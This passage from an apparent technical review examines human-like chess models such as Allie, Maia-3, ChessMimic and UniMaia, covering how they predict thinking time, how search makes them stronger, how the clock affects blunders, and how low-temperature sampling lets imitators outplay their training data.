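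Allie predicts thinking time before it chooses a move, so the prediction also averages across the moves people might play. If nine players out of ten take one second to recapture a piece and the tenth spends 11 seconds on a sacrifice, the average is 2 seconds. Allie would then wait 2 seconds before recapturing, twice as long as the people who recapture. Dziwniel and Lu connect this kind of averaging with a complaint from Allie's opponents that it took too long when there was only one reasonable move.

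Their own model predicts a separate distribution of thinking times for each legal move. Its average error was 2.33 seconds when it used the move the player made and 2.43 seconds when it averaged over the moves the player might have made, so knowing the move helped slightly. The clock mattered more. A version of the model without the clock had an average error of 3.45 seconds. When players had less than a twentieth of their time left and were moving in 1.2 seconds on average, this version predicted 3.1 seconds.

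Allie resigns when it gives the resignation token a higher probability than any legal move and its predicted result is worse than −0.9 from its own side. Under this rule, it resigned in 86.4% of the positions where people resigned and in only 0.1% of those where they played on. One opponent rated 1640 wrote that Allie resigned exactly when a human would, but another, rated 1940, had never managed to make it resign.

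### Search that stays close to human play

Allie's search builds on earlier work with Maia. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) noted that Maia 1900 plays well below the level of the players it imitates, except in bullet games, where people have the least time to plan. This suggests that Maia lacks the planning people do in slower games. But the original Maia study had found that adding search made predictions worse.

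The method is Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero also uses. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to the running average of every move along the line. At each step, the simulation follows the move with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + c · p(a | s) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

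Here Q(s, a) is the average value found so far after move a, N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and p(a | s) is the probability that a person would play it. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that people are likely to play and that the search has explored little. When the search ends, the program's new policy gives each move a probability equal to its share of the simulations.

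The constant c controls how closely the search follows human play. With a very large c, the simulations simply follow the human policy, and with a very small one, they pursue whatever has the highest value. Jacob and colleagues relied on a mathematical result that makes this trade-off explicit. Zhang and colleagues write it as

π = argmax_π Σ_a π(a) Q(s, a) − λ · KL(π ‖ p)

The new policy π gains from choosing moves of high value, and pays a penalty for diverging from the human policy p. The weight λ is roughly proportional to c divided by the square root of the number of simulations. (Jacob and colleagues put the two distributions in the other order for chess, which changes the exact solution but not the trade-off.) In this form, the solution is

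π(a) ∝ p(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

If people chose all moves equally often, this would be the noisy-rationality formula with β = 1/λ. Here, the human policy is the starting point and the values adjust it, so a move that people never play keeps a probability of zero, however good it is.

In the position where 12% of players lose their queen, if the safe move gives a 60% chance of winning and losing the queen gives 10%, with no draws, the two moves have values of 0.2 and −0.8. The probability of losing the queen then falls from 12% to 4.8% with λ = 1, to 1.8% with λ = 0.5, and to 0.1% with λ = 0.2. Search makes an imitator stronger by removing mistakes, including ones that people make. Whether it also makes the imitator a better predictor depends on how many of those mistakes the imitator had predicted too often.

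Jacob and colleagues tested this on three Maia models, with 50 simulations per move. The table gives the share of human moves that each model matched.

| Model and players' rating | No search | Strong pull towards human play (c = 5) | Medium pull (c = 2) | Weak pull (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |

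A search that departs too far from human play lowers prediction accuracy, which probably explains the loss in the original Maia study. A more cautious search raises accuracy slightly, most of all for the strongest players. The search also improved the predicted probabilities as a whole, not just the top choice. It had a far greater effect on playing strength. At the setting that best predicted players rated 1900, the version with search scored 88% against plain Maia 1900, equivalent to a lead of about 350 Elo points.

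### More search where people think longer

AlphaZero runs the same number of simulations for every move, but people do not spend the same time on every move. Zhang and colleagues therefore made the number of simulations proportional to the predicted human thinking time:

N(x) = ⌊k · t_θ(x)⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. The constant k is the same for all positions, and Zhang and colleagues chose it so that an average position receives 50 simulations. Even a long search of this kind is tiny compared with those of strong engines, which examine tens of thousands to millions of positions per move.

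Suppose the average predicted time is 4 seconds, so k is 12.5 simulations per second. In an easy position, the opponent has just captured a knight and the player can take back. Allie predicts 1 second of thought, so it runs 12 simulations. People recapture 95% of the time. Recapturing has a value of 0.1, while other moves leave the player a piece down and have a value of −0.8. With λ = 0.5, the formula above raises the probability of recapturing from 95% to 99%. The difference in value is visible after a single move, so further simulations would change little.

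Suppose Allie predicts that a person would think for 16 seconds in a critical position, so it runs 200 simulations. People play an attacking move there 70% of the time and a defensive one 30% of the time. The attack initially has a value of 0.3 and the defence 0.1, so a shallow search would raise the attack's probability to 78%. The longer search finds a strong reply several moves later, which lowers the attack's value to −0.4 and its probability to 46%, making the defence the more likely choice. A search fixed at 50 simulations might have missed the reply.

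More simulations would normally also reduce the weight on the human policy, because λ shrinks as the number of simulations grows. Zhang and colleagues prevented this by increasing c in proportion to the square root of that number. In a critical position, Allie therefore gets more accurate values but gives them no more weight relative to the human policy than in other positions.

The method assumes that people think longest where looking ahead is most useful. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) supports part of this assumption. In about 3,300 moves from blitz games by players rated 2000 or above, players moved faster when one move was clearly best. They thought longest when the best move was only about 10 centipawns (a tenth of a pawn) ahead. A difference that small hardly affects the result, so people spend some of their time on choices that matter very little. Thinking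 time shows where people found it hard to decide, which only partly overlaps with where a mistake would affect the result.

### Games against people

Zhang and colleagues then let people play against five systems on Lichess, collecting 7,483 blitz games with 2,412 players over several weeks. Three of the systems were versions of Allie that adapted to the opponent's rating: one without search, one with 50 simulations for every move, and one with the adaptive search. The fourth was Maia, using whichever model was closest to the players' ratings. The fifth, a "greedy" version of Allie, always received a rating of 2500 as input and played its most likely move instead of sampling.

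A well-matched system should score 50% against opponents of every rating. The researchers grouped opponents into 200-point rating bands and calculated the system's performance rating in each band using the International Chess Federation (FIDE) method. Under this method, a score of 50% gives a performance rating equal to the opponents' average rating, and a score of 75% gives one 193 points higher. The skill gap is how far the system's performance rating is from the opponents' average.

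| System | Mean gap | Largest gap | Performance against players rated 1100 | Performance against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest model | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, greedy | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Against players rated 1100, Allie without search was within 34 points of its opponents, closer than either version with search. But it scored only 11.1% against players rated above 2400. Fixed search closed about half of the gap to players rated 2500, and adaptive search closed all of it with the same average amount of computation.

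Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. If the games were split evenly, each system would have played about 1,500, with fewer than 200 in each rating band. Random variation would then shift the performance in a band by about 25 points, so even a perfectly matched system would show a mean gap of around 20. The difference between 49 and 80 is modest by this standard, but the difference between 2136 and 2528 is much too large to be chance. Strong players are rare, though, so the top band may have had fewer games.

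Zhang and colleagues say the adaptive version has grandmaster strength because its rating of 2528 is above the 2500 that grandmasters need. But that requirement is for FIDE ratings, which come from games played in person. According to a guess in *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search*, a forum post about another chess model, Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points higher than FIDE ratings for the same skill. On that estimate, the adaptive version is strong but short of a grandmaster. The post also points out that Lichess does not pair bots with players who ask for an ordinary game. People have to look for a bot and challenge it, so the opponents were not a random sample of Lichess players. Neither point affects the comparison between the five systems much, since they all played under the same conditions.

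### Strength without evidence of human-like thought

The result for strong players is surprising because the imitation loss trains Allie to reproduce human moves, mistakes included. A model that did this exactly for players rated 2500 would score 50% against them. Allie without search performed 364 points lower, so its predictions must have been wrong in ways that lose games. Its move-matching accuracy barely reflected this. Most positions have several acceptable moves, and a model can match people in most of them while giving slightly too much probability to a disastrous move in a few.

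Removing random sampling reduced the shortfall somewhat, but most of it remained. A sampled policy will occasionally pick an unlikely bad move. The greedy version avoids this, but it still lost three quarters of its games against players above 2400.

The most likely explanation is that strong players calculate, and the network cannot reproduce the outcome of their calculations in a single pass. Jacob and colleagues found some support for this by comparing time controls. If people plan more when they have more time, a model that plans should gain more in slower games, and it did. For players rated 1900, search improved accuracy by 0.8 points in three-minute games, 1.7 points in ten-minute games, and 2.2 points in games of 15 minutes with a 15-second increment. For players rated 1500, the gains were 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7 points. The figures for the slowest games are uncertain, with a margin of error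 of about half a point.

These findings fit the idea that search stands in for human planning, but they also have a simpler explanation. People play better moves when they are stronger or have more time, and search also produces better moves. Any method that improved Maia's play by a similar amount might make it play more like such people, whether or not it worked as they do. Zhang and colleagues mention a DeepMind network, trained on an engine's evaluations, that reached a very high level without any search during the game, so strong play cannot show that a system plans as people do.

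Move matching does not settle the question either. Allie matched 55.7% of human moves without search and 55.9% with either fixed or adaptive search. For players rated 2300 and above, adaptive search predicted moves better than no search, but fixed search did almost equally well. Searching more where people think longer made Allie about 200 points stronger against the best opponents but no better at predicting their moves. If adaptive search had captured something about how people think in critical positions, its predictions should have improved there. An average over all positions might hide such an improvement, so a fairer test would compare predictions only in the positions where people thought longest.

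There are also reasons to doubt the resemblance. A person who has worked out a combination plays its later moves quickly, but Allie runs a new search on every move. One opponent, rated 1998, noticed that Allie took several seconds to capture a rook at the end of a combination. Another, rated 2004, found it odd that Allie was willing to exchange pieces when it was already a piece down. People in that situation usually keep pieces on the board, because a complicated position gives the opponent more chances to go wrong.

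### Late blunders and the lack of a blind test

Opponents generally liked Allie. In a survey after the games, 28.9% strongly agreed that Allie played like a human, compared with 24.8% for Maia, and 38.6% strongly agreed that it was enjoyable to play, compared with 27.5% for Maia. But they repeatedly complained about blunders late in the game and long pauses over obvious moves. A player rated 2038 described Allie losing a piece for no apparent reason, with no tactic it could have overlooked.

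Zhang and colleagues found the complaint about late blunders hard to reconcile with their data, in which Allie predicted human moves more accurately as games went on. Both could be true, because endgames contain many obvious moves, which raise average accuracy, and a single blunder can still decide the game. Another possible cause of the blunders is that Allie's input leaves out the clock. Many late moves in the training games came from players with only seconds left, and the input does not distinguish these from unhurried moves. Allie may therefore make time-trouble mistakes late in the game even when it has plenty of time. The accuracy figures would not reveal this, because the test set leaves out human moves made in time trouble.

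All the opponents knew they were playing a bot, which Lichess had announced in *Play against @AllieTheChessBot, yet another human-like chess bot*. Players who know this may look for unnatural moves and find them. Zhang and colleagues suggest a proper Turing test, in which players do not know whether their opponent is a person of similar rating or a program. The survey shows that people preferred Allie to Maia, but it does not show that they would mistake Allie for a human.

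### Too little data, especially on slow games

Zhang and colleagues concluded that data limited Allie's accuracy more than network size did. Doubling the network to 774 million parameters raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, while halving the training data lowered it by 1.0. Halving the training but keeping all the data made almost no difference. They thought a dataset ten times larger was unlikely, because theirs already held a whole year of blitz games, a substantial part of the games available online.

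Maia-3 has since complicated that conclusion. Monroe and colleagues reached their 57.1% on the same test positions without search and with less than a quarter of Allie's parameters. Their model with 5 million parameters came within 0.3 points of Allie without search. Some of the improvement may come from data, since Maia-3 trained on two and a half years of games instead of one. But a network 70 times smaller probably could not have come so close if Allie had already learned everything it could from its games. The result also shows that better imitation can improve accuracy more than adding search to Allie did. It does not show that such a model could match strong players without search, which Allie needed to do so.

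Zhang and colleagues trained and tested Allie only on blitz games and left slower games for future work. More blitz games would not make up for the lack of slow ones. In Dziwniel and Lu's test set, which keeps the natural mix of games from May 2026, 49% of positions come from blitz, 38% from bullet and 13% from rapid.

Slow games also yield less data for the effort players put into them. A game with three minutes per player takes at most six minutes, while one with 90 minutes per player can take up to three hours. If both last 80 moves, they produce the same number of training examples, although each move in the slow game may have 30 times as much thought behind it. The record shows only the move chosen and the time it took, not the variations the player considered and rejected. Careful reasoning is therefore the kind that chess databases record least, and a model trained on them will learn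 mostly how people play when they rush.

Later models have made some progress on slower games. CSSLab has released versions of Maia-2 for rapid as well as blitz games. Dziwniel and Lu trained on equal amounts of bullet, blitz and rapid, but limited classical games to about 5% of those three combined. The project page for Allie, ippolito-cmu's *Allie the Chess Bot*, now directs users to a second version that supports all time controls. However, supporting a time control is easier than modelling it well. The comparison by Jacob and colleagues suggests that imitation without search falls furthest behind in slow games, though the slowest games they used are on the border between rapid and classical.

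## Chess under time pressure: models with and without the clock

The Maia models and Allie do not receive the time a player has left, so in a given position they make the same prediction for a player with two minutes as for one with two seconds. How much this matters depends on how much time pressure changes the way people play, which psychologists began studying well before these models existed.

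### Fast and slow play

Chess players find moves partly by recognising familiar patterns, which is quick, and partly by calculating variations, which is slow. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, used blitz tournaments to separate the two. Players with five minutes for a whole game get less than 5% of the normal time, so they can calculate very little. Yet in three samples of tournaments, blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings. They would be a poor guide to ratings if skill consisted mainly of calculation.

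That figure corresponds to a correlation of 0.9, so mostly the same people win at both speeds. This doesn't mean they play equally well at both, since the correlation would be the same if time pressure lowered every player's performance by 300 points. Burns also found that fast play narrows the differences between players, though less so among strong ones. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996) similarly reports that a top grandmaster performed only slightly below his usual level when he played about six other grandmasters at once and had little time for each move. But *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) cites older research in which obstructing calculation seemed to hurt experts more than novices.

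In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied single moves, whereas ratings summarise whole games. They used positions with at most six pieces, which computers have solved completely, so a lookup table gives the result with perfect play. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. In three-minute games on the Free Internet Chess Server, the blunder rate hardly changed until players had about ten seconds left, and then it rose steeply.

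The position mattered more than the clock. Let s be the share of legal moves that are blunders. Anderson and colleagues found that a simple formula roughly fits how often people blunder:

blunder rate ≈ s / (c · (1 − s) + s)

The constant c is how many times more likely a player is to choose any given sound move than any given blunder. It was about 15 for the online players and 100 for players in international tournaments. With c = 15, the formula gives a blunder rate of 6% when half the available moves are blunders and 13% when 70% are. Being short of time had a smaller effect than a 20-percentage-point increase in the share of moves that were blunders. Players rated in the 1500s blundered less often with 8 to 12 seconds left than with over a minute left in positions where that share was 20 points higher.

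Anderson and colleagues also tried to predict blunders, using a test set in which half the moves were blunders. Features of the position gave 75% accuracy, compared with 55% for the players' ratings alone and 53% for the remaining time alone. Adding ratings or time to the position features did not help. For moves made in the same position, the players' clocks still gave only 54%, against 62% for the player's rating. These results suggest that a model given the clock should gain little on most moves and more on the few that players make in their last seconds.

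### Where players spend their time

Players in the same study blundered more often on the moves they had thought about longest, even in identical positions. People think for longer when they don't know what to do, and they are then more likely to go wrong, so this doesn't show that thinking longer causes blunders.

Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, measured how well players choose when to think, using over 12 million Lichess games. For each position, they found the move Stockfish prefers after looking one move ahead, m₁, and the best move it finds with a search 15 deep, m₁₅. The benefit of thinking is then

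ΔU = U(m₁₅) − U(m₁)

where U is the chance of winning after the move, as judged by the deeper search. If the obvious capture loses to a sacrifice five moves later and a quiet queen move avoids it, ΔU is large. If both searches choose the same move, it is zero.

Players thought longer where ΔU was higher, at every time control, and stronger players adjusted their time more. As ΔU rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time increased by 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games, about 1% of the starting time in both. For any one player, the correlation within a game was weak, at roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Still, the time a player has left depends partly on how she used it earlier, and she may be short of time because her earlier decisions were hard.

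Kuperwajs and colleagues studied just two positions that recur often on Lichess, with over 12,000 moves from each, to control for differences between positions. Calculation brings no benefit in one position but raises the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points in the other. Players with more time thought longer in both, but their moves improved only in the position where calculation helps, and the improvement levelled off. The results were much the same whether the researchers compared time controls or the time remaining on the clock.

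This is evidence against treating haste as a uniform increase in random error. If haste only lowered β in the noisy-rationality formula, players' moves should have become worse and more varied in the first position too, but neither happened. However, this evidence comes from only two positions, and people who prefer fast games may differ from those who prefer slow ones.

### Averaging over clocks

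Without the clock, a model can do no better than predict the average of how hurried and unhurried people play. This follows from the imitation loss. Let x be everything the model receives, t the state of the clock, and q(a | x) the model's probability for move a. The expected imitation loss at x is

− Σ_t p(t | x) Σ_a p(a | x, t) log q(a | x)

Because q cannot depend on t, the two sums can change places:

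− Σ_a [ Σ_t p(t | x) p(a | x, t) ] log q(a | x)

This is the ordinary imitation loss, with the average in square brackets replacing the human probabilities, so the model minimises the loss by reproducing that average. Each clock state counts in proportion to how often it occurs with that input.

Suppose people make 20% of their moves in a hurry, and blunder on 15% of those and 5% of the rest. The best model without clock information predicts a blunder rate of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%, whether or not they are in a hurry. It plays slightly too weakly when people have plenty of time and far too well when they don't, blundering less than half as often as they do.

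This failure barely shows up in the usual measurements. If the model only has to predict whether the move is a blunder, its average loss is 0.254, compared with 0.243 for a model that is given the clock time. Move-matching accuracy might not differ at all. If the same sound move is the most likely one with or without time pressure, both models predict it and score the same. Clock information raises accuracy only where haste changes which move is most likely.

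The weights p(t | x) also depend on the board. Suppose a certain kind of endgame usually arises when players are short of time, so 60% of moves there are hurried. With the same blunder rates, the time-blind model predicts an 11% chance of a blunder instead of 7%. Its prediction partly accounts for time pressure because the position is correlated with it, so leaving out the clock reduces accuracy less than it first appears.

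### A matched pair of models

Dziwniel and Lu measured that loss by training two nearly identical models. Both use Maia-3's architecture, with about 23 million parameters, and both were trained for a million steps on the same 1.8 billion Lichess positions. The time-conditioned model receives information about time, while the time-blind model receives zeros in place of that information.

The time-conditioned model receives the starting time, the increment, the time each player has left, and the time players spent on the last eight plies. It processes this information as four extra tokens alongside the 64 tokens for the squares, so the clock can influence how it assesses any part of the board. The remaining times are on a logarithmic scale, so the difference between two and four seconds counts as much as that between one and two minutes.

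The test set has about 1.5 million positions from games played in May 2026, later than any of the training games. Dziwniel and Lu grouped the positions by the share of the starting time that the player had left.

| Time left | Time-conditioned | Time-blind | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 54.76% | 54.18% | 0.58 |
| 20–50% | 59.41% | 58.60% | 0.81 |
| 5–20% | 59.60% | 58.45% | 1.15 |
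| Less than 5% | 59.05% | 56.61% | 2.45 |
| All positions | 56.19% | 55.46% | 0.73 |

The gain is small overall and largest in severe time trouble, as expected from the human evidence. It also appeared in three further pairs of models, trained for a quarter as long from different random starting points. In these, the gain averaged 0.61 points overall and 2.36 in severe time trouble, and every time-conditioned model beat every time-blind one.

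Only 3.2% of the test positions come from severe time trouble, so they contribute about a tenth of the overall gain. Part of the remaining gain may arise because the time-blind model is not given the time control or the clock, so it cannot distinguish a one-minute game from a ten-minute game even on the first move. The overall gain of 0.73 points therefore measures the combined value of all the information about time.

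The gain was larger for stronger players, rising from 0.61 points for those rated 1200 to 1500 to 0.91 for those rated 2100 to 2500. Dziwniel and Lu suggest that strong players' responses to the clock are easier for a model to learn because these players manage their time deliberately and have practised time scrambles. This agrees with Anderson and colleagues, who found that extra time reduced the blunder rate proportionally more for higher-rated players.

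Move quality shows the difference between the models more clearly than accuracy does. Dziwniel and Lu sampled moves from both models in 329,000 positions and compared their average centipawn loss with that of the people who played those positions. The time-conditioned model stayed within a few centipawns of the human average at every level of time pressure. In severe time trouble it was 1.4 centipawns weaker than people, a difference that chance could explain. The time-blind model was too weak when players had plenty of time and 14.9 centipawns too strong when they had almost none, as expected of a model that averages across levels of time pressure.

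Time affects more than the choice of move. The time-conditioned model predicted results and thinking times better than the matching model without the clock. It was also correct in 29% of the resignations it predicted, compared with 20% for the other model, although it caught slightly fewer of the real ones (45% against 50%). Johnson found a large effect on results using a very simple model. Given one won game and one lost game, a formula based only on the two players' ratings rated the won game higher 56% of the time. Adding the clocks raised this to 62%.

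### Changing only the clock

Players in time trouble face different positions from players with time to spare, so comparing the two groups mixes the effect of the clock with the effect of the position. Dziwniel and Lu therefore kept the positions the same and changed the information they gave the model about time. They used 183,426 positions in which the player was short of time. In the most severe cases, people blundered on 11.6% of moves. The time-conditioned model blundered on 11.4% when given the true clock information, but on 9.0% when given false information that the player had plenty of time and had been moving at a comfortable pace. The time-blind model blundered on 9.5%.

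Because the boards were identical, the drop from 11.4% to 9.0% must come from the model's use of the clock. The time-blind figure lies about a fifth of the way from 9.0% to 11.4%, which fits the averaging formula if the model gave the hurried policy a weight of about 20% on these boards. This is only a rough reading, because the clock has more than two states and the figures come from one training run per model.

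The same experiment suggests that much of the rise in blunders comes from the boards themselves. With plenty of time, the time-conditioned model blundered on 9.0% of moves on boards from severe time trouble. On another sample, which covered all levels of time pressure, it blundered on 5.2% of moves with a full clock and 8.8% with 2% of the time left. The samples may differ in other ways, but the gap between 5.2% and 9.0% is wide enough to suggest that people short of time tend to be in more dangerous positions.

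The time-blind model's results support the same reading. The model reproduced most of the decline in people's play without any information about time. In severe time trouble, it lost about 121 centipawns per move and people lost 136, compared with 60 for people with plenty of time.

Johnson provides a second set of human figures, from 100,000 blitz positions. A blunder here is a move that costs at least 200 centipawns.

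| Time left | Positions | Human blunder rate |
|---|---|---|
| More than 120 seconds | 70,500 | 8.5% |
| 60–120 seconds | 17,165 | 11.8% |
| 30–60 seconds | 5,940 | 12.2% |
| 15–30 seconds | 3,109 | 13.0% |
| 5–15 seconds | 2,633 | 13.1% |
| Less than 5 seconds | 655 | 15.0% |

The blunder rate nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom, but the largest increase is between the first two rows, where few players are short of time. This is probably because positions with more than two minutes left come mostly from early in the game, before the pieces are in close contact. The last increase, from 13.1% to 15.0%, looks more like an effect of haste, but with only 655 positions in the bottom row it could be chance. Smaller errors are less sensitive to the clock, and the share of moves that lost at least 100 centipawns stayed between 18% and 21% in every row.

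Johnson also ran his own models, ChessMimic, on the same positions with different clock times. There are 14 models, one for each rating band, each with about 9 million parameters. The move models receive the time left to the player to move, but not the opponent's. In 2,800 positions, he set this clock first to 120 seconds and then to 1 second, and calculated the average centipawn loss from the probability the model gave each legal move. The loss rose from 88 to 116 centipawns. The most likely move changed in only 16% to 21% of positions, but its average probability fell from 55% to 47%, and the lost probability went to worse moves. ChessMimic had learned mainly that hurried players choose less reliably, and only sometimes that they prefer a different move.

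The loss increased in all 14 bands. It rose by 42 centipawns for players rated below 1000 and by 23 for those above 2200. However, the increase was slightly larger for the strong players as a proportion of their usual loss (38% against 32%).

Altering a model's input shows what the model relies on, but not what made people blunder. Both models learned from games in which players ran down their own clocks. A player with five seconds left when most would still have a minute may have been confused by the game, tired or distracted, and any of these could cause a blunder even if she had more time. Training a model to predict her moves does not require it to separate these causes from the shortage of time. Some altered inputs also describe situations that rarely occur. For example, players seldom reach a long endgame in a one-minute game with most of their time unused, so the model's prediction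 for that case may be an extrapolation.

An experiment in which researchers set the time limits would come closer to an answer, and Kuperwajs and colleagues describe one using a simpler board game, four-in-a-row. Judging by a model fitted to their choices, players planned further ahead when they had more time, but they did not play better, possibly because they also overlooked more. If chess is similar, time pressure may change how people think in ways that a single blunder rate doesn't capture.

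### Why hurried moves are easier to predict

In the accuracy table, both models matched more human moves in severe time trouble than with plenty of time, which looks odd because people play worse in time trouble. The time-conditioned model's accuracy rose from 54.76% to 59.05%, and the time-blind model's rose by more than two percentage points.

Haste itself is unlikely to explain why the model predicts moves better in time trouble. When Johnson shortened the clock but kept the position the same, the probability of the most likely move fell, so the model's first choice should have been right less often. The positions players face in time trouble must therefore be easier to predict. They come late in the game, when there are fewer pieces and often fewer legal moves, and many moves are forced replies to a check or a capture. Early positions, which make up much of the group with plenty of time,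 often offer several equally good moves, and no model can match every player's choice among them.

Models have to be compared on the same positions to judge how well they handle time trouble, and in that comparison the time-blind model fell furthest behind. Its higher accuracy in late positions does not show that it handles time trouble particularly well, since one mistake there can still decide the game.

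### The comparison with Maia-3

Dziwniel and Lu also trained a time-conditioned model with 79 million parameters, the same size as the released Maia-3 model they tested it against. They first checked that their test procedure reproduced Maia-3's published accuracy of 57.1%. They then compared the two models on games from May 2026, starting with Maia-3's own test conditions and adding back what those conditions leave out.

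| Test positions | Number | Maia-3 | Time-conditioned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz, without openings or play after either clock falls below 30 seconds | 515,927 | 57.46% | 57.88% | 0.42 |
| All blitz | 721,907 | 57.04% | 57.60% | 0.56 |
| All time controls | 1,485,359 | 55.45% | 56.79% | 1.34 |

In severe time trouble the gap was 4.92 points. Some of this may be due to differences in training method, amount of training and training data rather than to the clock. Maia-3's training data include only blitz games and exclude play in time trouble.

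The time-conditioned model leads Maia-3 by about 0.9 points on the blitz positions that are in the table's second row but not its first. It leads by about 2.1 points on the positions in the third row but not the second, which are mostly from bullet and rapid games, and these account for about four fifths of its overall advantage. Maia-3 was not trained on such games, so it would probably have done worse on them even with a clock.

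To isolate the clock's contribution, Dziwniel and Lu replaced the remaining times and recent pace in their larger model's input for each position with those from a random position at the same time control. In severe time trouble, this removed 4.3 points of the 4.9-point margin, and they conclude that the clock accounts for nearly all of it.

That conclusion is probably too strong, because a model given wrong clock times predicts worse than one trained without a clock. In the invented example, a model with a shuffled clock would treat 80% of the hurried moves as unhurried and predict a blunder rate of 5% for them. A model trained without a clock would predict 7%, which is closer to the true 15%. The matched pair avoids this problem, and in that comparison the clock and time control together added 2.45 points. If they add about the same to the larger network, they explain about half of the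 4.9 points, and data and training explain the rest. Training the larger model without the clock and time control would settle the question, but Dziwniel and Lu did not do this.

### Missing inputs and missing data

A model can fail to predict a player's moves in a time scramble because its input doesn't show that the player is short of time, or because it wasn't trained on moves people made in scrambles. The models differ in both their inputs and their training data.

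| Model | Time-trouble moves in training | Remaining time as input |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, Maia-2 and Maia-3 | Left out below 30 seconds | No |
| Allie | Included | No |
| Dziwniel and Lu, time-blind | Included | No |
| Dziwniel and Lu, time-conditioned | Included | Yes, for both players |
| Johnson, ChessMimic | Included | Yes, for the player to move |

The two faults should produce different errors. In the invented example, a model that learned from all the moves but has no clock predicts a blunder rate of 7% for everyone. A model that learned only from unhurried moves predicts 5% for everyone, which is exactly right for unhurried players but even less accurate than 7% for hurried ones. Filtering out moves made in time trouble therefore makes a model better at imitating unhurried play, which is a reasonable choice for a practice opponent that never gets into time trouble.

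Each fault also needs a different fix. Training the model without a clock on more of the same games would not help, since 7% is already the correct average. Adding a clock to the model trained on filtered games would not help much, because it would have no examples of how people play with four seconds left. Dziwniel and Lu report only Maia-3's accuracy, not the quality of its sampled moves, so their comparison cannot show whether Maia-3 errs in the way the example predicts.

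ChessMimic has both the data and the clock input, at least for blitz, but it is not clearly more accurate overall. On Johnson's April 2026 test, which includes time trouble, it matched 56.2% of moves. In every rating band it fell between the Maia-3 models with 5 million and 23 million parameters, about where a model of its size would be expected to fall. Johnson did not train a version without the clock, so this result doesn't show that the clock was useless. But the result, like the matched pair, suggests that the clock adds little to accuracy averaged over all moves.

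Access to the clock does not guarantee good predictions of thinking time. ChessMimic's thinking-time model receives both players' clocks and the increment, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.41 with the real times. Allie reached about 0.70 without the clock, though on a different test set. Johnson attributes most of the gap to his model treating thinking time as a choice among 30 intervals.

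### The clock in words, and games from elsewhere

In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) instead supplied clock information through written prompts. They kept a strong chess network fixed and trained a second network to steer it according to prompts describing, for example, the players' ratings and the opening. They then trained a version called UniMaia-Aux further, with prompts that could also state the time control, the remaining time and how long the previous move took.

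The results are weak evidence that clock information helps. On 25,000 Lichess positions, adding it raised UniMaia-Aux's accuracy from 54.8% to 55.5%, but the original UniMaia scored 55.9% on the same positions without it. The extra training had lowered accuracy by more than the clock information raised it. Siu and Istead emphasise that UniMaia-Aux beat Allie, which scored 53.9%, but the original UniMaia also beat Allie.

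They also tested the models on 25,000 positions from over-the-board games, where adding time details lowered UniMaia-Aux's accuracy from 60.9% to 58.7%. This may be because the model had learned what the clock means only from Lichess, where players can enter a reply before the opponent has moved and many games last only a few minutes. Tournament players have to move the pieces by hand and may have hours. The wording of the prompts may also have contributed, since Siu and Istead found that small changes to a prompt can noticeably alter the model's play, and clock times may not have been available for many of these games.

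All the models in this comparison learned about time only from Lichess games. Blunders also rise during the last few seconds in the games that Anderson and colleagues studied from another site, but those were fast online games too. A time-conditioned model that matches human blunder rates on Lichess may still predict poorly for a tournament player with five minutes left for ten moves.

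## When a model trained on many players outplays each of them

A model that imitates many players learns a mixture of their habits. If it reproduced that mixture exactly, it would play about as well as they do on average. But in *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024; not the team behind Allie) trained chess models that played better than anyone in their training data. The result depends on how the model picks a move from its predicted probabilities, and on whether the players make the same mistakes.

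### ChessFormer and its rating caps

ChessFormer, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, is a small language model with 50 million parameters. It receives only the text of the game so far and writes the next move one character at a time. It is unrelated to Chessformer, the architecture that Monroe and colleagues designed for Maia-3 two years later.

The researchers trained three versions of ChessFormer on Lichess games from 2023, limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. To rate each version, they had it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, whose Lichess ratings they had estimated from games against the Maia bots. A version lost the game if it failed to write a legal move in five attempts.

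The version capped at 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 to 1500, and the version capped at 1300 reached about 1500. Under Elo's formula, a player rated 450 points above her opponent should score about 93%. The version capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. The other two exceeded theirs only when the researchers sampled their moves at a low temperature.

### How temperature removes mistakes

Temperature is a setting that makes a model's choices more or less varied without retraining it. If p(a | x) is the probability the model gives to move a, then at temperature τ it plays the move with probability

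p_τ(a | x) = p(a | x)^(1/τ) / Σ_b p(b | x)^(1/τ)

At τ = 1, the model plays each move with the probability it predicts for that move. Below 1, likely moves become more likely, and as τ approaches 0, the model always plays the most likely one. (The proofs in the paper use a slightly different formula with the same limit.) ChessFormer's best results came at τ = 0.001.

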